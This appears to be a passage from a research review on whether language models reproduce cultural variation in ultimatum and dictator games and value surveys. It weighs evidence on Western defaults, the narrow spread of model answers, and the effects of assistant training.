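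Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how far a model's offers are from human ones on average. Suppose also that the model's error has a standard deviation of 8 points between societies, and its answers to a single prompt have a standard deviation of 10. With S societies and N runs each, the standard error is √(8²/S + 10²/(S × N)). With five societies, it is 3.6 points whether each has 100 runs or 1,000. With twenty societies and 100 runs each, it is 1.8.

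Even the number of societies can overstate the evidence, because neighbouring countries resemble each other and so are not independent observations. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open-weight models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as respondents from 30 countries. For each question, Wang correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones. The median correlation was 0.44 for the better model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Predicting each country's average from those of its neighbours gave 0.55.

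Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of 16 countries, using the country's Global Preferences Survey scores for trust and five other traits. The training used only whether each score was negative, and three pairs of countries had the same pattern, so there were really 13 different versions. They then asked the models trust questions from the World Values Survey without naming a country. The models' ranking correlated at 0.74 with the original trust scores.

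The result on the order test is no evidence that the models had learned anything about trust beyond the signs of the scores, which were used in training. All seven countries with non-negative trust scores ranked above the nine with negative ones, and a ranking that did this but was otherwise random would have an average correlation of 0.74. The models' correlation with how people in those countries answered the same questions was 0.32, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.77. With only sixteen countries, the interval is too wide to establish whether the models agreed with people at all.

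### When averages match but the spread doesn't

A model that always offers 45% matches the average of a population in which half the people offer 50% and half offer 40%, but not the variation. There were early signs that models vary too little. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2024 study in which Mei and colleagues compared chatbots with people in several games and found that people's choices were more extreme and more varied.

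Mei and colleagues also measured how likely each answer would be among people. On average across the games, a random model answer was more likely than a random human answer. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) warns that a model can get the best possible score by always giving the most common human answer, so a higher score doesn't mean the models were more human than humans. Suppose 50% of people offer half, 30% offer 40% and 20% offer 20%. A random person's offer has an average probability of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A model that always offers half scores 0.5, even though half of the people offer something else.

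Newer models have the same problem. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) compares 1,000 ultimatum offers from each of three models with human offers. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always offered 40 coins out of 100. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because all 1,000 agents had the same prompt and a temperature of 0.

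Each agent then received the traits of a different person from a survey of 1,000 Americans, including altruism and attitudes to risk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's offers spread out more, but Gemini's mostly moved from 40 to 50. With the better of two sets of traits for each model, the distance between the model's distribution and the human one fell by 14% to 33% for offers and by 58% to 69% for acceptances. Real individual traits seem to help models match human responders much more than human proposers.

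In Wang's surveys, the standard deviation of Qwen's answers was about 0.6 times that of human answers. When Wang repeated a run, 95% of the variation within countries was random, so the respondents' characteristics had almost no effect. Raising the temperature could increase the spread to the human level, but it would not make the model better at distinguishing generous respondents from selfish ones.

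Averages can also hide other mismatches. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had models play 121 cooperation games that people had played before. People cooperated 48% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 40% and Qwen2.5 7B 57%. The two models missed the human average by similar amounts, but only Llama cooperated in much the same games as people did. Even a model that matched the human rate in every game could be choosing at random with the right probabilities, whereas only 12% of the people seemed to choose at random. The others followed recognisable rules, such as never risking falling behind the other player.

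If a model's offers vary too little within each society, culture also explains too large a share of their variance. Among people in the small-scale societies, that share was about 12%. If a model matched every society's average offer but had half the human standard deviation within each society, the variance within societies would fall from 88% to 22% of the human total, while the variance between societies would stay at 12%. Culture's share would then be 12/(12 + 22), or 35%.

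A set-up that ranks countries well may not give the answers closest to people's. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues measured the distance between the models' answers and human answers on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Their trained models, which ranked countries well by the original trust scores, averaged 0.49. The untrained model with the country's name in its prompt was closer to people, at 0.37, but its ranking had almost no correlation with those scores (−0.07). The runs weren't strictly comparable, so the exact differences are uncertain.

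### Results for each cue

The table applies the four tests to each kind of cue. "Not run" means that a limited search found no suitable comparison in a bargaining game.

| Test | Language | Nationality label | Cultural profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Not run | Not run; in surveys, depends on the answer format | Offers: failed (5 of 10 pairs). Rejections: passed for the Hadza |
| Order | Not run | Not run; in surveys, partly passed (median correlation 0.52) | Offers: failed (ρ = 0). Rejections: too few societies |
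| Size | Not run | Not run; in surveys, failed (slope about 0.1) | Offers: failed (slope 0.03). Rejections: slope about 0.5 in three societies |
| Spread | Not run | Not run; in surveys, failed (ratio about 0.6) | Can't be run, because no agent chose a single offer |

The language column is empty because there are no human data to compare with the model results. Studies of other tasks give mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared two models' risky choices with those of people in four cities, including Hong Kong and Nanjing. For those two cities, the models' choices were further from the human data when the prompts were in Chinese than when they were in English, even though Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that prompting in a population's own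 language sometimes improved simulated survey answers, but the effect varied between models and languages.

The survey results in the label column come from Wang. When the prompt gave only a respondent's age and gender, Qwen's country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. But the simulated averages varied only 0.22 times as much between countries as the real ones, so the slope of simulated against real averages was roughly 0.52 × 0.22, or 0.11. Two countries 20 points apart in reality would be about 2 points apart in the simulation.

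This is the opposite of the exaggeration that Ferraz and colleagues found with selfishness. But the models and tasks differed, so neither result can be used to predict how the prompt "You are a Japanese student" would affect an offer.

The direction of Wang's results depended on how the prompt presented the answer scale. With the full profiles, Qwen ranked countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. On ten of those, the numbers ran opposite to the wording, as when a low number meant strong agreement. When Wang tested a smaller set of questions with the ends of the scale labelled in words, adding the country's name improved most of the rankings it had previously made worse. A model that mixed up the amount given with the amount kept in a dictator game would similarly reverse the direction of a difference.

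Researchers could start filling the label column using existing human data. In the dictator games in Hamburg and Cairo, German and Egyptian givers differed by about 11 tokens, which is enough for the direction and size tests. The student games in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo would be less useful, because they showed little difference for a model to reproduce. The 15 small-scale societies differ much more, and there are enough of them that a model could order them imperfectly and the match could still be statistically significant.

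## Whether models default to Western norms

González Bonorino and colleagues used ChatGPT without a cultural profile as a stand-in for WEIRD people. Their choice reflects a common view that models default to WEIRD norms because people in WEIRD societies wrote most of the text that models learn from. In its strongest form, the view is that a model whose prompt names no culture answers as WEIRD people do, whatever the task, prompt language or developer. On this view, the model should also resemble other populations less the further their culture is from that of the United States. The main evidence comes from surveys and thinking tasks that don't involve dividing money.

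### Surveys and thinking tasks

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues gave a GPT model questions from the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, trust, politics and family. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Across 262 variables, GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group including Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those of nations such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

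GPT's answers tended to be less similar to those of nations culturally more distant from the United States. Similarity was measured as the correlation between GPT's answers and a nation's average answers. Across the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, the correlation between similarity and distance was −0.70, so distance accounts for about half of the variance in similarity.

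A nation's similarity to GPT was even more closely related to its income per person and its Human Development Index, with a correlation of 0.85 for each, so the pattern may have as much to do with wealth as with Western culture. GPT's answers were closer to Americans' than to Ethiopians', but they didn't quite match any nation's, and GPT was an outlier on two of the main dimensions along which nations differ.

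The thinking tasks gave similar results. In one, GPT chose the two most closely related words from a set of three, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". WEIRD people tend to pair things of the same kind (hair and beard), while others more often pair things that are used together (hair and shampoo). Over 20 such sets, GPT's choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In another task, GPT listed ways an "average person" might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal characteristics, as WEIRD people do, rather than family and social roles.

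These results date from 2023, and the paper doesn't specify which version of GPT it tested. A 2024 study by Tao and colleagues asked five GPT models ten survey questions on subjects such as happiness, trust, the importance of God and whether abortion can be justified. They told each model to answer as an average human being and placed its answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which scores a country's answers on two scales, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values. The models' answers fell near those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling a model that it came from a particular country often moved its answers closer to that country's, but sometimes moved them further away.

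Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models and 30 wordings of the prompt. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten landed in its self-expressive half. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also reports that models told to answer as a "typical person" landed in a Western position, though among Catholic European countries.

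The general direction therefore seems reliable, but a model's exact position doesn't. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2, both American, were about 6.4 map units apart in Nguyen and Ahmad's results. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries. Most of the 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the main exception.

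### Newer models and other languages

The best test on recent models suggests that they default to the answers they predict Americans would give, which differ from the answers Americans actually give. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, are in ten situations. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had already rated the same 150 scenarios.

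Each model estimated the average ratings in every society and then rated the scenarios with no society named. For three of the four models, the ratings without a society were closest to the model's own estimate for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. This wasn't because the American estimates were typical, since between 39 and 80 other societies were closer to the average. But when Eriksson and colleagues compared the ratings without a society with people's actual answers, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest out of 90 societies.

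The same could happen in a bargaining game. A model might give away half the money in the dictator game because it associates Americans with fairness, even though American students usually give much less. A researcher could check by comparing the model's default offer, its offer under the label "You are an American student", and the offers of real American students.

Most of this research used English prompts, which could suggest a Western setting. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) instead used the languages in which each country's survey had been conducted. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, rated how justifiable 13 actions are on a scale from 1 to 10. Its ratings varied considerably between languages, but they matched the survey results best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

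How the model's answers compared with public opinion depended on the topic. In every language, its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex clustered around those typical of WEIRD countries. The paper describes these answers as stricter than public opinion in other countries, but it also says WEIRD countries are more accepting, so the model was probably more permissive. On cheating on taxes, taking bribes and avoiding fares, the model was stricter than people in almost every country. On political violence, it was generally more permissive than people were, and its answers varied more between countries than people's answers did. A WEIRD default would explain the first result but not the other two.

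### Models built outside the West

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked ten models from the United States, Europe and China 63 survey questions in 11 languages. All of the models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. If a model's norms came from its training text or its developer's culture, the Chinese models should have leaned towards China, but there was little sign of this. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance. The comparison covered only 11 countries, and one of the four that the models leaned towards, Japan, is not Western.

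Nguyen and Ahmad tested three versions of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and all three were in the self-expressive half of the map. They also tested AceGPT, a model trained further on Arabic text, which refused to answer a question about national pride and so had no valid position. When Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the missing answer with the midpoint of the scale, AceGPT's nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. All the prompts were in English, so the models might have answered differently in Chinese or Arabic.

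An older comparison, *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024), did find differences between Chinese and American models. It tested four models from each country, including Ernie 4.0 and GPT-4, on nine dimensions from a large international survey of workplace culture. The models answered 900 open questions about what they would do in a given situation. A panel of four models then scored the answers from 1 to 7, with the scoring adjusted to agree with human judges. The table shows results for five of the nine dimensions.

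| Dimension | People in China | Chinese models | People in the US | American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to family or organisation | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Rewards for collective action | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Gender equality | 3.7 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Assertiveness | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Fairness, generosity and kindness | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |

The two groups of models differed significantly on seven of the nine dimensions. On five of those seven, the difference was in the same direction as between people in the two countries, and on the other two, loyalty and assertiveness, it was reversed. The Chinese models were closer to people in China than to Americans on only four of the nine dimensions. Both groups of models scored higher on gender equality than people in either country.

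One question was a little like a division game. A professor could give a bonus point to each student who returned a form, or to the whole class if enough students did. All four American models chose to reward individuals, while three of the four Chinese models chose the group reward. But the Chinese models answered in Chinese and the American ones in English, so the difference could come from the language rather than the model.

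Chinese models show no common pattern in the bargaining games. In the dictator game, DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing, Kimi K1.5 gave 37% and DeepSeek-V3 almost always gave half, though they were not all given the same prompts. None of these is close to the 17% that unprimed participants playing for yuan gave in Jiao and Zhao's experiment.

In Eom and Khandwekar's newer haggling data, Qwen3.7 Flash reached fewer deals in English than Gemini 3.6 Flash. Without data from human negotiators playing under the same rules, we cannot say which model's deal rate is more Western.

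### Why an offer near half isn't enough

Western students offer 40% to 45% in the ultimatum game, and several small-scale societies offer similar amounts. The Orma of Kenya offered 44%, the Au of Papua New Guinea 43% and the Aché of Paraguay 48%. A model's offer of 45% is therefore consistent with a default to Western norms but isn't evidence for it.

An even split in the dictator game is more generous than what Western students typically give, but close to what Western adults outside universities give. Anyone claiming that a model has a WEIRD default therefore has to specify which group they mean before looking at the results. Students are the more natural choice, because the term WEIRD was coined to criticise psychologists' reliance on them.

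Even a model's offers in two games may not show which population's norms it follows. In the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave 31% as dictator and offered 45% as proposer. Those figures are close to the student averages but even closer to those of the Orma, a group of Kenyan herders who gave 31% and offered 44%. That match is not enough to conclude that GPT-5.1 defaults to Orma norms.

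### A sharper test

A better test would use behaviour that differs more between populations. The table lists three kinds, with Western students as the benchmark.

| Behaviour | Western students | Populations that differ | Default data for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer minus dictator gift | About 10 to 25 points | Tsimane: 5 points. Students in Cairo: not always positive | Ten models, from −31 to +16 points |
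| Minimum acceptable offer | About half reject 20% | Tsimane and Machiguenga: almost no low offers rejected | Average minimums for six models, from 0.2% to 47% |
| Response to hyper-fair offers | Nearly all accepted (students in Hamburg) | Au, Gnau and students in Cairo: many rejected | Very little |

A model with a WEIRD default should match the students on all three measures and offer 40% to 45% in the ultimatum game. The ultimatum offer distinguishes the students from the Hadza, who are much like them on the first two measures but offered only 33%.

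Four of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested have a gap within the student range: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Opus 4.1. Of these, only GPT-5.1 also offers between 40% and 45% in the ultimatum game, while Gemini 2.5 Pro offers 38%. But the prompts included advice to make low offers, so neutral prompts could give different results.

The data on minimum acceptable offers come from other models. If half of a group rejects an offer of 20%, a typical minimum is around 20%. Of the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested, DeepSeek-R1 came closest to that figure, with an average minimum of 16%, but it offered only 33%. Llama 3.3 offered 44%, which a student might also offer, but its average minimum was 10%.

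There is almost no evidence on how models respond by default to hyper-fair offers, which give the responder more than half the money. Studies usually ask for the minimum offer a model would accept, which can't show whether it would reject a higher one. Aher and colleagues tested every whole-dollar offer up to $10, but on older models and with players whose surnames came from the US census. A new study would need to present each possible offer to the model separately, without naming the players.

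No model appears to have been tested on all three behaviours with the same neutral prompts, so none has passed. A pass would also need careful interpretation, because a model could repeat published student results from memory. The test also can't yet fully separate students from the Orma, because the first experiments with the Orma produced no offers low enough to show how they respond to low offers.

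### Training to be helpful and fair

A rival explanation is that default offers come from how companies train models to behave as assistants, rather than from any population's norms. A model first learns to predict text, which produces a base model. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. These ratings usually reward answers that seem helpful, fair and harmless, and an equal split is easy to defend on those grounds.

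This would explain why many models are more generous than the people they supposedly resemble. Cook and colleagues, for example, estimated guilt well above the human figure for most of the models they tested. It would also explain why GPT-4o mini condemned tax cheating more strictly than almost every population in the study by Vicario and colleagues, and why Chinese and American models favoured gender equality more than people in either country.

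The effect of a model's role also supports this explanation. Gu's chatbots demanded more when acting for a human, and Mistral Small 3.1 gave almost nothing when advising a dictator. A helpful assistant would try to protect its user's money. A cultural norm about sharing wouldn't obviously cause such a large difference between playing and advising.

But training to be helpful doesn't always make a model generous. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 are both trained assistants, yet they gave nothing as dictators. The three-part test could also check this explanation. If a model simply prefers equal splits, it should offer half in both games, so the gap between its offers should be close to zero instead of the 10 to 25 points seen in students.

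The most direct evidence about training comes from a survey experiment in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026). Ziaei gave models short descriptions of people from 12 countries and had them predict each person's answers to World Values Survey questions. The experiment mainly compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with Tulu 3, a series of assistants built from it. The table shows how much the models' answers varied within countries, relative to people's answers.

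| Model | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3, after all training | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The base model's answers varied slightly more than people's in both WEIRD and other countries. After the first stage of assistant training, they varied less than people's, especially outside the WEIRD countries, and later stages barely changed this. So in this family of models, the difference between WEIRD and other countries arose during assistant training. Some of the base model's variation was probably noise, since it exceeded the human level, but its distribution of answers was closer to people's than that of any other model tested.

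The result may not hold for all models, because Qwen 3.5 9B had almost no gap between the two groups of countries. It is also about how much the answers vary for described people, not the average answer when no culture is named. A model could lose variety in this way and still make the same default offer.

Defenders of the WEIRD account can reply that ideas of helpfulness and fairness also come from particular cultures. Atari and colleagues point out that societies disagree about what counts as harmful or offensive, and ask whose feedback developers use to correct their models. If Western raters prefer an equal split, training on their ratings would teach the model a Western norm even if the pretraining text did not.

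However, training on human feedback doesn't seem to make a model resemble the average Westerner. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn describe a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues that compared nine models with American public opinion and found that recent models trained on human feedback matched it worst. Ziaei cites the same study as finding that such models lean left and represent older Americans poorly. These results fit the idea that models pick up the norms of particular groups, but they could also result from the developers' instructions to the raters.

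Playing the games with base Llama 3.1 70B and with Tulu 3 after each stage of training would show when a preference for equal splits appears. If the base model already gave half as dictator, assistant training would not be needed to explain the preference. If the preference appeared only after training, researchers could train two copies of the base model on the same questions and instructions, each with ratings from a different country, such as Germany and Egypt. Different offers from the two copies would suggest that the raters' norms affect the offers, while equal splits from both would suggest that the raters' country matters little. No published study appears to have tried either experiment with the ultimatum or dictator game.
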